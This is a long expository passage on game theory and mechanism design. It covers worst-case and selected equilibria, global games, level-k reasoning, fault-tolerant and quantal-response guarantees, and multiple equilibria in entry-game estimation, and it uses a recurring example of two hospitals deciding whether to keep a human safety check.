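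But the fixed rule now gives the wrong answer every time. The regulator can reduce this loss by applying the rule in more cases and making its two answers more alike. With only two possible facts, the guarantee approaches the best payoff the regulator could get in any equilibrium. But if the official's share falls to zero, the guarantee collapses. Iakovlev concludes that an organisation worried about the worst equilibrium should never fully automate such decisions.

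Guarding against the worst equilibrium loses more when there are more than two possible facts. In an example with three types of bank, Iakovlev shows that every mechanism with a truthful equilibrium also has a less informative one. In another example, an insurer gets about 0.21 without asking applicants anything and 0.27 in the best equilibrium of the best mechanism, but can guarantee only 0.23. It gets that guarantee by asking a yes-or-no question, because richer questions give applicants more room for manipulation.

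Even these guarantees exclude equilibria in which the informed person always sends the same message. No mechanism of this kind can remove those equilibria, so Iakovlev assumes they do not occur, citing evidence that people tend to avoid such behaviour. A proof for every equilibrium would have to cover them.

### Better worst cases can mean worse best cases

Rules that improve a game's worst equilibrium can raise its price of stability, which is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible outcome. In a game described by payoffs, a higher price of stability means that the best equilibrium achieves a smaller share of the highest possible total payoff.

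Suppose two inspectors each choose one program to inspect, and each program has a value that counts only once even if both inspect it. An inspector who inspects a program alone earns its full value. If both choose the same program, each earns a fraction f of its value, and the designer picks f.

- **f = 0.** Some best assignment is always an equilibrium, because an inspector's pay is exactly what they add to the total. But suppose inspector 1 can choose X or Y, each worth 10, and inspector 2 can choose X or Z, with Z worth nothing. If inspector 1 takes X, inspector 2 gains nothing by leaving Z. The total is then 10, although 20 was possible.
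- **f = 0.4.** Inspector 2 would now move to X for a payment of 4, and inspector 1 would then move to Y. The bad equilibrium survives only if Z is worth at least 4, which makes the total at least 14 out of 20.

If the inspectors don't randomise, raising f from 0 to 0.4 lifts the guaranteed share of the best total from 50% to 70% across all games of this kind, but it can lower the total in a particular game. Suppose both inspectors can choose between X, worth 10, and W, worth 3.9. With f = 0.4, each earns 4 by sharing X, so in the only equilibrium nobody inspects W and the total is 10 out of 13.9, or 72%. With f = 0, one inspector would take W, and the total would be the full 13.9.

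The best equilibrium's guaranteed share falls from 100% to about 71%. We can prove it falls no further using the potential, which counts a program at its value if one inspector chooses it and at 1.4 times its value if both do. The potential is therefore between 1 and 1.4 times the total. The outcome with the highest potential is an equilibrium, so its total is at least 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the best possible total. A designer who can tell the inspectors where to start should choose f = 0, and one who can't should choose an f close to 0.4.

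## Can one argue instead that only one equilibrium will be played?

Guarding against a bad equilibrium is worthwhile only if that equilibrium might be played. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme proposed a way to rule some equilibria out. Models often have several equilibria partly because they assume that everyone knows the payoffs exactly and knows that everyone else does. In what Carlsson and van Damme called a global game, each player instead sees the payoffs with a small private error. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) proves that, in games with two players and two actions, repeated deletion of dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors become negligible.

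### One threshold for two hospitals

In the hospital illustration, suppose a hospital's payoff from keeping the human check is x if the other hospital keeps its own and x − 3 if it doesn't, while the payoff from dropping the check is always 2. The original game has x = 3. If both hospitals know x exactly, then whatever the other does, each does better to drop the check when x is below 2 and to keep it when x is above 5. When x is between 2 and 5, "both keep" and "both drop" are both equilibria.

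Now suppose each hospital has only its own estimate of x, with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5, and nothing else hints at the value. A hospital then thinks the other's estimate is equally likely to be above or below its own. The deletion, which Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, set out for a rescaled version of this game, goes as follows:

1. A hospital whose estimate is below 2 drops its check, because keeping would pay it less than 2 on average even if the other kept.
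2. A hospital whose estimate is exactly 2 therefore expects the other to drop with probability at least 1/2. Keeping pays it at most 2 − 3/2 = 0.5, so it drops too. The same calculation rules out keeping for every estimate below about 2.60.
3. With 2.60 as the new cutoff, the calculation raises it to 2.94, then 3.15, then 3.28, and so on.
4. The climb ends where a hospital whose estimate equals the cutoff is indifferent. That requires x − 3/2 = 2, so x = 3.5.

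Deletion from the top works the same way. Hospitals with estimates above 5 keep their checks, so keeping is the only sensible choice above 4.40, then above 4.06, and so on until the cutoff falls to 3.5. The only rule that survives deletion from both ends is to keep the check if the estimate is above 3.5 and drop it if it is below. If x is 3 and the errors are small, both hospitals drop their checks.

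The argument doesn't assume that the hospitals are in equilibrium, only that they are rational and that their rationality and the structure of the game are common knowledge. But it requires the hospitals to do a lot of reasoning. With errors of 0.5, four rounds are enough to show that a hospital with an estimate of 3 drops its check, but with errors of 0.05 it takes more than fifteen.

Morris and Shin reply that players can reach the same answer with a simple rule. A hospital at the cutoff thinks the other is equally likely to keep or drop its checks, and the surviving strategy is the best response to that belief. With very many hospitals, one at the cutoff does not know how its estimate ranks among the others, so it should treat every share of hospitals keeping their checks, from none to all, as equally likely. Game theorists call these Laplacian beliefs. If the payoff from keeping the checks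 is x minus 3 times the share of hospitals that drop them, the cutoff is again 3.5.

### What the defenders gain

Relying on equilibrium selection makes policy cheaper. A subsidy of just over 0.5 per hospital raises the payoff from keeping to more than 3.5, so the theory predicts "both keep" at a total cost of just over 1. When both hospitals know the payoffs, eliminating the "both drop" equilibrium costs more than 4 with equal subsidies, or just over 2 if only one hospital is paid.

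A subsidy just over 0.5 is enough only if the errors are negligible. With a subsidy of 0.6 and errors of 0.05, each hospital keeps its check with probability 97.7%, and both drop theirs about once in 1,900 cases. With the same subsidy and errors of 0.5, each keeps its check only 58% of the time, and both drop theirs 18% of the time. Getting back to one in 1,900 would take a subsidy of 1.5 each, or 3 in total, which eliminates most of the saving.

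The theory also predicts how behaviour changes with circumstances, which a list of equilibria often can't show. Suppose a shared training fund reduces the loss from keeping a check alone from 3 to L. The cutoff becomes 2 + L/2, so at x = 3 the prediction switches to "both keep" once L is below 2. An analyst who requires safety in every equilibrium sees no improvement until L is below 1, when keeping the check becomes better even if the other player drops it. Such predictions, which economists call comparative statics, are a large part of the method's appeal.

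Morris and Shin go further and argue that the multiple equilibria were an artefact of assuming common knowledge of the payoffs and certainty about others' behaviour. Modellers made these assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable, but they let people's beliefs coordinate perfectly. The global game is more realistic in this respect. Its only equilibrium can still be a bad one, such as a bank run or "both drop".

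The theory therefore predicts that the original hospitals will not settle on "both keep", even though it is better for everyone, so an analyst who uses selection to avoid worst-case reasoning still arrives at the worst equilibrium.

### A different small doubt, a different answer

The global game adds one particular kind of doubt to the hospital game. Other kinds of doubt that are just as small, in one sense, lead to a different equilibrium.

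Suppose x is 3, but the hospitals initially thought 3 and 6 equally likely. Hospital A learns x. If x is 3, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer acknowledges it, A's acknowledges the acknowledgement, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability 0.6, and the exchange ends when one is lost.

- If x is 6, A keeps its check, because keeping pays at least 3.
- If B receives nothing, it thinks x is 6 with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%. Keeping pays it at least 0.625 × 6 = 3.75, so it keeps its check.
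- If A knows that x is 3 but receives no acknowledgement, its message got lost with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6), or about 71%, in which case B keeps. Keeping pays A at least 0.71 × 3, or about 2.14, so it keeps too.

The last step applies however many messages get through, so keeping is the only rationalizable choice. If the hospitals had initially thought that x might be 0 instead of 6, the same steps would make dropping the only rationalizable choice. After twenty messages, the hospitals in both cases know that x is 3, know that the other knows, and so on through many layers. An analyst who can check only the first ten layers of their beliefs can't tell which case is true, even though the outcomes are opposite.

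This is a version of Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 e-mail game. Weinstein and Yildiz's *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* turns it into a general theorem. A type now includes a player's whole hierarchy of beliefs. For any type in a model with finitely many types, and any action that is rationalizable for it, there are types with almost the same beliefs, up to as many layers as you like, for which that action is the only rationalizable one. Further small changes to those types don't alter this.

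Defenders of global games are right that a small change in players' beliefs can eliminate multiplicity, but depending on the change, any rationalizable action can become the only one left. A selection theory's prediction therefore survives small errors about people's beliefs only if it holds for all rationalizable behaviour, in which case the analyst didn't need the theory. Weinstein and Yildiz's *Robust predictions in infinite-horizon games* extends the result to repeated games. Any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could secure alone can become the only rationalizable payoffs after a suitable change in beliefs.

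There are two serious replies. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris (1997) count a model as close to the original only if the players initially gave the original payoffs a probability near 1. The argument that leads to "both keep" then fails, because keeping requires more than 2/3 confidence in the other hospital at every step. If messages rarely get lost and A receives no acknowledgement, A thinks it about equally likely that its own message or B's reply was lost. The argument that leads to "both drop" still works, because even odds are enough to make a hospital drop its check. If x might be 0 with probability only 1%, and messages get lost 1% of the time, both hospitals drop their checks however many messages get through. So the risk-dominant outcome is special where everyone can identify a common starting point, such as a known rate of faults. Weinstein and Yildiz are concerned with situations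 that have no such starting point.

The other reply is that their theorem may allow too wide a range of doubts, since it assumes that each action is dominant for some possible payoffs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that this means relaxing all common knowledge about payoffs, which is often an unnecessarily demanding test. But global games need dominance too. If a law made it common knowledge that x lies between 2.5 and 4.5, neither action would be dominant at any possible x, so the deletion could not start. "Both keep" and "both drop" would then remain equilibria even with noisy estimates.

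### When people can see the same thing

Private errors select one outcome because they stop people from predicting one another. Public information can bring the other equilibria back because it makes these predictions easier.

Angeletos and Werning, in *Crises and Prices*, show how much is enough in a game where many people decide whether to attack a status quo, say by withdrawing their money from a bank. The status quo has a strength θ and falls if the share of people attacking exceeds it. If everyone knows θ and it is between 0 and 1, the status quo may stand or fall. Now give each person a private estimate of θ with an error of standard deviation σx, and everyone the same public estimate with an error of σz. The equilibrium is unique, whatever the public estimate, if and only if

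σx < √(2π) · σz², or about 2.5 σz².

If the public error is 0.2, private errors must be below 0.1. If a better public report halves the public error to 0.1, private errors must be below 0.025. Early work by Christian Hellwig also studied the effect of public signals on this problem.

Even when the equilibrium stays unique, public information can determine what it is. Weinstein and Yildiz give an example, based on one by Morris and Shin, in which players put great weight on a public signal although their private signals are much more accurate. In the hospital illustration, a pessimistic enough public report would move the cutoff from 3.5 towards 5, and an optimistic enough one would move it towards 2. Uniqueness then doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know what the report will say.

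So far, the quality of public information has not depended on what individuals know. But prices reflect private information and make it public. Angeletos and Werning let people trade an asset, whose value depends on θ, before they decide whether to attack. The price is then a public signal whose error is proportional to the square of the private error. Halving the private errors cuts the public error to a quarter, so the largest private error compatible with uniqueness falls to a sixteenth. If the constant of proportionality is 1, private errors of 1 give a public error of 1, and the equilibrium is unique. Private errors of 0.5 give a public error of 0.25, but uniqueness would then need private errors below 0.16, so there are several equilibria again.

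This reverses the original argument, since here multiplicity is certain when people are nearly perfectly informed. The same happens without a market if everyone sees a noisy signal of how many others are attacking. A public register of hospitals that have dropped their checks would be such a signal. But the result depends on how the information becomes public. If the asset's value reflects θ only loosely, the price stays noisy however much people know, and uniqueness returns when private errors are very small.

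A policy can also reveal information. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) studies a policy maker who knows θ and can raise the cost of attacking before people choose. If the cost is fixed at r, the status quo falls exactly when θ is below 1 − r, so a higher r protects it for more values of θ. But when the policy maker chooses r, intervening reveals that θ is intermediate, because strong policy makers don't need to intervene and very weak ones don't find it worthwhile. There is an equilibrium in which people ignore the policy and the policy maker never intervenes. There are also infinitely many in which people attack less once r reaches some level, and the policy maker raises r to exactly that level when θ is intermediate.

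A regulator who offers the cheap subsidy of 0.6 after studying the hospitals' records tells them something about what it found, and they may disagree with the regulator's theory about how to react. *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2013) finds that the policy maker can restore a unique equilibrium by committing to a policy before learning θ. So the regulator should fix the subsidy by rule before it sees the records. This commitment is hard to sustain because weak policy makers would be better off keeping the option to intervene.

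### What groups of students did

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the theory on 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona, in 25 sessions of 15 people. In each of 16 rounds, everyone made ten choices between a safe option A, which paid T, and a risky option B, which paid Y if at least 15(80 − Y)/Z people chose it and nothing otherwise. Y was a random number between 10 and 90. Everyone saw Y in 13 sessions, while in the other 12 each person saw only a private number within 10 of Y. T was 20 for half of each session and 50 for the other half. Z was 100 or 60, and B needed more people to succeed when Z was 60.

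About 92% of the inexperienced participants' strategies involved no dominated choices and had a clear threshold, with A chosen below it and B above. The table compares the values of Y at which groups began to succeed with B to the global game's predictions. For the sessions where everyone saw Y, the prediction is the limit as the errors become negligible.

| T and Z | Private numbers: predicted | Private numbers: observed | Everyone saw Y: predicted | Everyone saw Y: observed |
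| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 and 100 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 33.3 | 26.6 |
| 20 and 60 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 40.5 |
| 50 and 100 | 61.0 | 52.8 | 60.0 | 51.6 |
| 50 and 60 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 64.0 | 52.8 |

As the theory predicts, the thresholds rose when the safe option paid more and when B needed more people. T and Z together explained 82% of the variation in thresholds. The predicted values were wrong, by more than 11 points with T = 50 and Z = 60. In most conditions people chose B more readily than predicted, which put them closer to the payoff-dominant rule of choosing B whenever Y exceeds T. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), reaches similar conclusions.

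Public information lowered the thresholds by about 2.5 points but didn't make behaviour erratic, even though it brings back multiple equilibria. Groups that saw Y separated success from failure at least as cleanly as the others. So within a session, a group usually settled on one threshold and kept it.

Different groups settled on different thresholds, though. The midpoints between failure and success ranged from about 33 to about 48 across the nine sessions with inexperienced participants in which everyone saw Y, with T = 20 and Z = 60. When T was 20, thresholds were also about 5 points lower in groups that had played with T = 50 first, perhaps because they had learned to trust the group in that stage. Neither difference is reflected in the payoffs, which are all the theory uses.

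In the hospital illustration, keeping the check is the risky option, so bolder behaviour than predicted would make safety more likely. But people can also be less bold than predicted. With private numbers, T = 20 and Z = 60, one group still sometimes failed at values of Y just below 53, although the theory predicted success from about 42. An analyst who treated 42 as the threshold for safety would have been wrong about that group.

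Other experiments disagree about which equilibrium people play. Heinemann and colleagues cite work by John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil in which pairs of players reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium even in unfavourable conditions, while groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practice in easier ones. Antonio Cabrales, Rosemarie Nagel and Roc Armenter found that people converged on the risk-dominant equilibrium, with or without private errors. Heinemann (2024), in *An experimental test of the global-game selection in coordination games*, reports that the global-game prediction fits a high proportion of choices when the players are in identical positions. When their positions differ, the global-game prediction is no longer the best response to Laplacian beliefs, and people's choices fit that best response better.

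This matters because real participants are rarely identical. The theory also becomes less definite outside the simplest games. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner prove that if people's actions reinforce one another, one strategy profile survives for any number of players and actions, but which one may depend on fine details of the errors. They also give conditions on payoffs under which those details don't matter.

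### When a safety proof can assume selection

A proof that assumes only one equilibrium will be played needs an additional premise about what the players know, and the analyst must be able to check it. This is easiest when engineers control the information. Suppose the players are programs that all apply the same threshold, and each has its own sensor, with no shared feed and no view of the others' actions. Because the engineers set the threshold, they can calculate how often sensor errors will lead to a bad outcome. Even then, the errors must be independent, since a common fault could push every program across the threshold together.

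With people, the premise is harder to defend. The analyst would need to show that:

- extreme payoffs, at which each choice is best whatever others do, are really possible in people's minds;
- private information is accurate enough compared with everything public, including prices, news and the policy itself;
- the selected outcome doesn't depend on the shape of the errors;
- the payoffs are far enough from the threshold to allow for both errors and the differences between groups seen in the laboratory.

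Reflexive systems usually fail the second condition. If a regulator publishes a forecast that both hospitals will keep their checks, each hospital can see it and knows that the other can too. A published safety case that relies on selection is visible in the same way, and may itself become the signal on which people coordinate.

The harm a wrong prediction could do also matters. A city choosing between two toll schemes can reasonably use the selected equilibrium, because a wrong prediction adds some travel time and the city can change the tolls. If one occurrence of "both drop" could kill patients, an observed habit of cooperation is weak protection, since the groups in the experiments formed different habits under identical payoffs. In that case, the proof needs to cover at least every equilibrium, and every rationalizable choice if the analyst knows little about people's beliefs.

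Angeletos and Pavan take a position between the two, accepting that their game of attack and defence has many equilibria but keeping the private errors. They use a form of repeated deletion to find what all the equilibria share. In every equilibrium, for example, a weaker status quo is at least as likely to collapse as a stronger one, and policy makers intervene only when they are neither very weak nor very strong. These results hold however people choose among the equilibria, even if they use an irrelevant public signal, but they fail if everyone knows θ exactly. A safety proof could likewise use private errors to discard some equilibria and then check all the rest. It would still have to assume that the errors exist, but not that they leave a single outcome.

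## Does the guarantee hold for people who do not reason as the theory assumes?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that people best-respond, either to what others do or to a defensible belief about it. But people who face unfamiliar rules often think only one or two steps ahead. They also make mistakes, and some care about other people's costs or want to do harm.

### Reasoning that stops after a few steps

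In level-k models, a level-0 player acts by a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and each higher level best-responds to the level below it. Level 0 mostly describes what people imagine others will do. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) reports that the estimated share of real level-0 players is usually zero or very small.

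Such players' strategies can fall outside the set of equilibria. In a variation on the hospital example, suppose the two hospitals treat the same patients in turn, so one human check protects everybody. A hospital's payoff is 2 if it keeps its check. If it drops the check, its payoff is 3 when the other hospital keeps its own and 0 when the other drops it too. In the equilibria where neither hospital randomises, exactly one keeps its check. In the mixed equilibrium, each keeps its check with probability 2/3, so both drop their checks one time in nine.

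If level 0 chooses at random, dropping the check is worth 1.5 to a level-1 hospital, less than keeping it, so it keeps the check. A level-2 hospital is certain that the other will keep its check, so it drops its own. When two level-2 hospitals play, both drop their checks. The property "at least one hospital keeps its check" therefore always fails between them, although it holds with probability at least 8/9 in every Nash equilibrium.

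A proof for all rationalizable behaviour would have covered this case. Crawford notes that a level-k choice always survives k rounds of deletion, so a proof that needs only two rounds covers everyone at level 2 or above.

The assumption about level 0 also determines which equilibrium the higher levels play. In the original hospital game, every higher level drops its check if level 0 chooses at random, but keeps it if level 0 keeps the check out of habit.

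### The incentive conditions that remain

De Clippel, Saran and Serrano (2016), in *Level-k Mechanism Design*, ask which social choice functions a designer can implement when people may have any mixture of levels from 1 up to some limit of at least 2. Every mixture must lead to the right outcome. Since these people's beliefs are often wrong, one might expect the designer to be able to exploit them and implement more functions than equilibrium theory allows. But the function f must still be incentive compatible, meaning that honesty is a best response to honesty. This is true even if the designer can choose how level 0 behaves:

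1. Take a level-2 person who expects everyone else to be at level 1. The mechanism must give the right outcome for that combination, so this person expects the outcome that f prescribes.
2. If they would rather have the outcome that f prescribes for another of their types, they could send that type's message. Their own message would then not be a best response.
3. If they are indifferent, the other type's message is also a level-2 choice, so it must lead to the right outcome too. Both types must then have the same outcome under f.

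Honesty must therefore be strictly better than any lie that could change the outcome.

This condition is also sufficient if level 0 is honest. The designer asks people for their types, and every level reports honestly, apart from lies that don't affect the outcome. Bad equilibria may still exist, but nobody's reasoning leads to them. In the illustration of three hospitals that share a review team, no mechanism is robust to all beliefs once the weight γ on each of the others' types reaches 0.5, but with an honest level 0, all the hospitals still report honestly.

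If level 0 is not honest, the dependence between people matters again. Suppose each hospital expects the others' types to average 0.2, but level 0 reports random numbers that average 0.5. With γ = 0.3, a level-1 hospital understates its type by 0.3 × 2 × 0.3 = 0.18 to correct for the others' exaggeration. Level 2 then overstates by about 0.11, and level 3 understates by about 0.06. With γ = 0.5, the size of the misreport stays at 0.3 at every level. With γ = 0.7, it grows from 0.42 at level 1 to 0.59 at level 2 and 0.82 at level 3 (ignoring that reports must lie between 0 and 1).

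De Clippel and colleagues can handle random level-0 behavior when people care only about their own types and those types are independent. In a simple version, each person sends a report and a number between −1 and 1. The designer uses the report if the number is exactly 0, and otherwise draws a type for that person from the known distribution.

A level-1 person thinks the others will almost never pick 0, so the designer will draw types for them. This is equivalent to facing honest people, so the best response is an honest report with a 0. A level-2 person expects the others to do this and does the same. But the argument fails if people expect the others' first instinct to be 0, which is an obvious number to pick. De Clippel and colleagues warn that level-0 behaviour may depend on the mechanism and call for experiments.

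Some functions cannot be implemented if level 0's behaviour doesn't depend on its private information. In another example, two hospitals each hold a code, 0 or 1, and the program is sound if the codes match. Both hospitals want to drop their checks exactly when the program is sound. A level-1 hospital facing a level-0 hospital that acts at random thinks a match is as likely if its own code is 0 as if it is 1. Its preferences are the same in both cases, so no mechanism can give it a reason to reveal its code.

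Level-k implementation has one advantage over implementation in equilibrium. *Continuous level-k mechanism design* (de Clippel, Saran and Serrano, 2023) finds that requiring a mechanism to tolerate small modelling mistakes adds almost no further conditions for level-k implementation, but makes implementation in equilibrium very demanding.

### When the designer knows people's levels

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, without a subsidy, no voluntary mechanism has an equilibrium in which a buyer and a seller trade whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does. Crawford revisits their problem with level-k traders, whose values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. In a double auction, the buyer names a bid and the seller an ask, and they trade at the average if the bid is at least as high as the ask.

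- In the standard equilibrium, they trade if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4, which happens 28% of the time.
- Two level-1 traders, who think the other side names a random price, need a gap of 1/2. They trade 12.5% of the time.
- Two level-2 traders expect the other side to bargain hard, so they concede more. They need a gap of about 1/6 and trade about a third of the time.

With full efficiency, the traders would trade half the time. If both are known to be at level 1, the auction's outcome is not incentive compatible, because a buyer with a value of 0.5 never trades and would gain by bidding like a buyer with a value of 0.75. This doesn't contradict the theorem of de Clippel and colleagues, which requires the same outcome at levels 1 and 2.

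A designer who can observe levels can tailor the mechanism to them, but the best such mechanism usually exploits traders' mistaken beliefs, which a public regulator might find hard to defend. If the designer can't observe levels, Crawford shows that, special cases aside, the best mechanism that makes honesty optimal at every level is a posted price, which both sides accept or refuse. When values are spread almost evenly, a price of 1/2 leads to trade 25% of the time. The total gain from trade is about 0.125, against 0.14 in the double auction's equilibrium. This loss is modest, and traders don't have to predict each other's behavior.

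*Mechanism design with level-k types* (Kneeland, 2017) concludes, more optimistically, that efficient trade is always possible if the outcome may depend on people's levels.

### Dropping correct beliefs altogether

*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) generalises these results by letting people hold any expectations that a given theory allows, correct or not. Full implementation of a single function then still requires incentive compatibility exactly when each type of each person has at least one solution of the mechanism in which they would not gain by imitating another of their types. Different people can have different solutions in mind. Level-k reasoning and rationalizability both satisfy this condition.

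In cursed equilibrium, people underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know, so they may not notice that they would gain by imitating another type. A designer could then implement functions that are not incentive compatible, but the guarantee would fail as soon as people noticed this gain.

The requirement is weaker when the designer accepts a set of outcomes instead of one. One person can then expect one acceptable outcome while another expects a different one, and each person's incentive can come from the outcome that person expects. This is impossible when beliefs are correct, because everyone then expects the same outcome.

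### People who may do anything

Kfir Eliaz's theory of fault-tolerant implementation (2002) assumes that up to a given number of people are faulty, and that nobody knows who they are or what they will do. *Fault Tolerant Bayesian Implementation in Exchange Economies* (Doghmi and Ziad, 2007) extends the theory to private information, and gives misunderstanding the rules and making mistakes as reasons for faults. In a fault-tolerant equilibrium, each person's choice must be optimal given what the non-faulty people do, whoever the faulty people are and however they act. The outcome must also be right despite the faults.

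Eliaz proved that versions of Maskin's monotonicity and no veto power, adapted to k faulty people, are enough to tolerate those faults if there are at least three people and k is below n/2 − 1. For one faulty person, this condition requires at least five people. This is roughly because Maskin's mechanism has to respond to an honest dissenter. If one person may be faulty, both that person and an honest dissenter may disagree with the rest, and the mechanism can identify the consensus only if the rest outnumber them.

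Allowing for faults can also remove bad equilibria. Suppose three liable hospitals report on a flawed program and the majority decides. It is a Nash equilibrium for all three to report that the program is sound, but not a fault-tolerant one with k = 1. If one hospital reports the truth by mistake, a second truthful report changes the majority. Honest reporting is the only equilibrium that remains, and two honest hospitals outvote a faulty one. But with five hospitals and one fault, the false consensus is a fault-tolerant equilibrium, because two truthful reports can't outvote three false ones. Even with three hospitals, the argument needs each one to take the possibility of a fault seriously.

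### Mistakes that are rarer when they cost more

In quantal response models, people sometimes choose a worse option, but less often the more they lose by it. In the usual version, the odds of choosing the better of two options are e^(βg) to 1, where g is the gain from choosing it over the other and β measures how precisely people choose. In a quantal response equilibrium, people also predict one another's error rates correctly.

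The table applies this to the original hospital example, with and without a fine of 2.5 for dropping the check. When there are several quantal response equilibria, it uses the one in which the hospitals keep their checks most often.

| Chance of a mistake that costs 1 | Both drop, no fine | Both drop, fine of 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | 0.006% | below 0.0001% |
| 3.9% | 0.7% | below 0.0001% |
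| 4.7% | 99.5% | below 0.0001% |
| 27% | 65% | 0.1% |

Without the fine, safety collapses between the second and third rows. Each hospital's mistakes give the other less reason to keep its check, so both drop it more often, and at an error rate of about 4.3% the good equilibrium disappears. With the fine, one hospital's mistakes don't weaken the other's reasons to keep its check, so safety declines gradually.

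Price of anarchy bounds also weaken gradually as players make more errors. A player with d options whose errors follow this formula loses at most (ln d)/β on average compared with the best option, so the smoothness bound for players with regret applies. For twenty drivers choosing between two routes with β = 10, errors raise the bound of 2.5 times the optimal cost by at most 1.5 × 20 × 0.069, or about 2.1.

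Crawford notes that quantal response predictions must be computed numerically and depend on the assumed pattern of errors. A designer who uses them should therefore test several patterns.

### Kinder drivers, worse guarantees

Suppose each player minimises (1 − α) times their own cost plus α times the total cost, so that α = 0 means selfish and α = 1 means fully altruistic. One might expect the price of anarchy to fall as α rises. But in congestion games with affine costs, Ioannis Caragiannis and co-authors proved that it is at most

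(5 + 4α)/(2 + α),

which rises from 2.5 at α = 0 to 2.8 at α = 0.5 and 3 at α = 1. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2011), in *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games*, show that the bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria and that some games reach it.

The three-player circle game shows how this happens. Suppose each player's long route includes one extra road that no other route uses, with a delay equal to its number of users. If everyone takes the long route, each player's delay is 6, and the total of 18 is three times the optimum of 6. A player who switched to the short route would cut their own delay to 5, but would add 3 to other drivers' total delay on the roads they joined and remove only 2 on the roads they left. The total would stay at 18, so a fully altruistic driver has no reason to switch, although a selfish one would.

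The effect is stronger when players share fixed costs equally. Suppose ten players with α = 0.5 all use a facility that costs 20, when another could serve them all for 1. A player who switched alone would save 1 but raise the group's total cost by 1, because the group would then pay for both facilities. These cancel, so everyone stays. Chen and colleagues prove that the worst ratio for n players is n/(1 − α), which is 20 here, compared with 10 for selfish players.

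Altruism improves the best equilibria even while it worsens the worst. In the congestion games, the upper bound on the price of stability is 2/(1 + α), which falls from 2 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. Altruism therefore helps a designer who can choose the equilibrium, but it weakens the guarantee for one who can't. There are exceptions. For example, when drivers each choose one of the same set of parallel roads, the price of anarchy for equilibria without randomising falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises.

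### Players who want to do harm

The price of malice measures how much malicious players worsen the price of anarchy, using the best outcome without them as the benchmark. If ten saboteurs join ten drivers on the only road between two towns, and the delay equals the number of vehicles, everyone's delay doubles. The ratio of the drivers' delay to this benchmark is therefore 2, but it would be 1 if the benchmark were the best the drivers could do given the saboteurs.

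For affine congestion games, the 5/2 bound still holds in the first sense. If the saboteurs' routes are fixed, each saboteur adds a constant delay to the roads they use, so the remaining drivers are playing another affine game. But the bound does not limit how bad the benchmark can become.

Protection is stronger in games where players' contributions to total welfare have diminishing returns. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Avrim Blum and co-authors that, in these games, players without regret still achieve at least half of the best welfare when additional players behave arbitrarily. Such results help only if the saboteurs can't cause the harm directly. If one malicious hospital can release a dangerous recommendation alone, no assumption about the other hospitals rules out that harm.

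### What the laboratory supports

Experiments support level-k models mainly for people's first encounters with a game. Crawford accepts that people with enough experience of similar games often learn to play an equilibrium, but points out that a newly designed rule may have to work the first time. He puts most people at level 1 or 2, with perhaps some at level 3. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2017) designed a game to measure levels and found higher ones. Levels 2 and 3 were the most common, about 30% of players were at level 1 or below, and 25% were at level 4 or above. De Clippel and colleagues cite evidence that the same person's level varies from one mechanism to another, so these percentages may not hold for a new mechanism and would need testing there.

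Error rates are no easier to transfer. In the Frankfurt and Barcelona experiments, about 8% of inexperienced participants' strategies didn't fit the expected pattern. Although this is a different measure from the error rates in the table, a hospital guarantee that fails once mistakes reach 4.3% is hard to justify given this result.

Even a rough distribution of reasoning levels can be used to estimate how often a cheaper guarantee would fail. In the original hospital illustration, subsidising only hospital A relies on B working out that A will keep its check. If B is at level 1 and assumes that A chooses at random, B drops its own check. With the levels Benndorf and colleagues found, this would happen about 30% of the time. Subsidising both hospitals costs twice as much, but each then keeps its check however few steps ahead it thinks.

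## How can the model be fitted when several equilibria could have produced the data?

The guarantees so far assume that people's payoffs are known, at least roughly. A regulator applying them to real hospitals must estimate the payoffs from the hospitals' behaviour. Economists face the same task when they infer firms' profits from the markets those firms enter. If the model has several equilibria, different payoffs can explain the same behaviour equally well, and a proof that holds for only some of those payoffs may not hold for the real system.

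### An entry game that predicts too much

Suppose two firms each decide whether to serve a market. Each firm has a shock, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how attractive the market is to it. The shocks are independent, and all values are equally likely. The firms know both shocks, but the analyst knows neither. A firm enters if its shock is above 0.3 when its rival stays out, or above 0.7 when its rival enters.

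- Neither firm enters if both shocks are below 0.3, which has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- Both enter if both shocks are above 0.7, which also has probability 0.09.
- If both shocks are between 0.3 and 0.7, there are two equilibria, because either firm can enter and keep the other out. This has probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- "Only firm 1" is the sole equilibrium if firm 1's shock is above 0.3 and firm 2's is below 0.3 (0.21), or if firm 1's is above 0.7 and firm 2's is between 0.3 and 0.7 (0.12). The total is 0.33, and the same holds for firm 2.

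Statisticians usually estimate a model from its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. But this model gives only a range, from 0.33 to 0.49, for the probability of "only firm 1". If the analyst counts the 0.16 difference in full for both firms, the probabilities of the four outcomes add up to 1.16.

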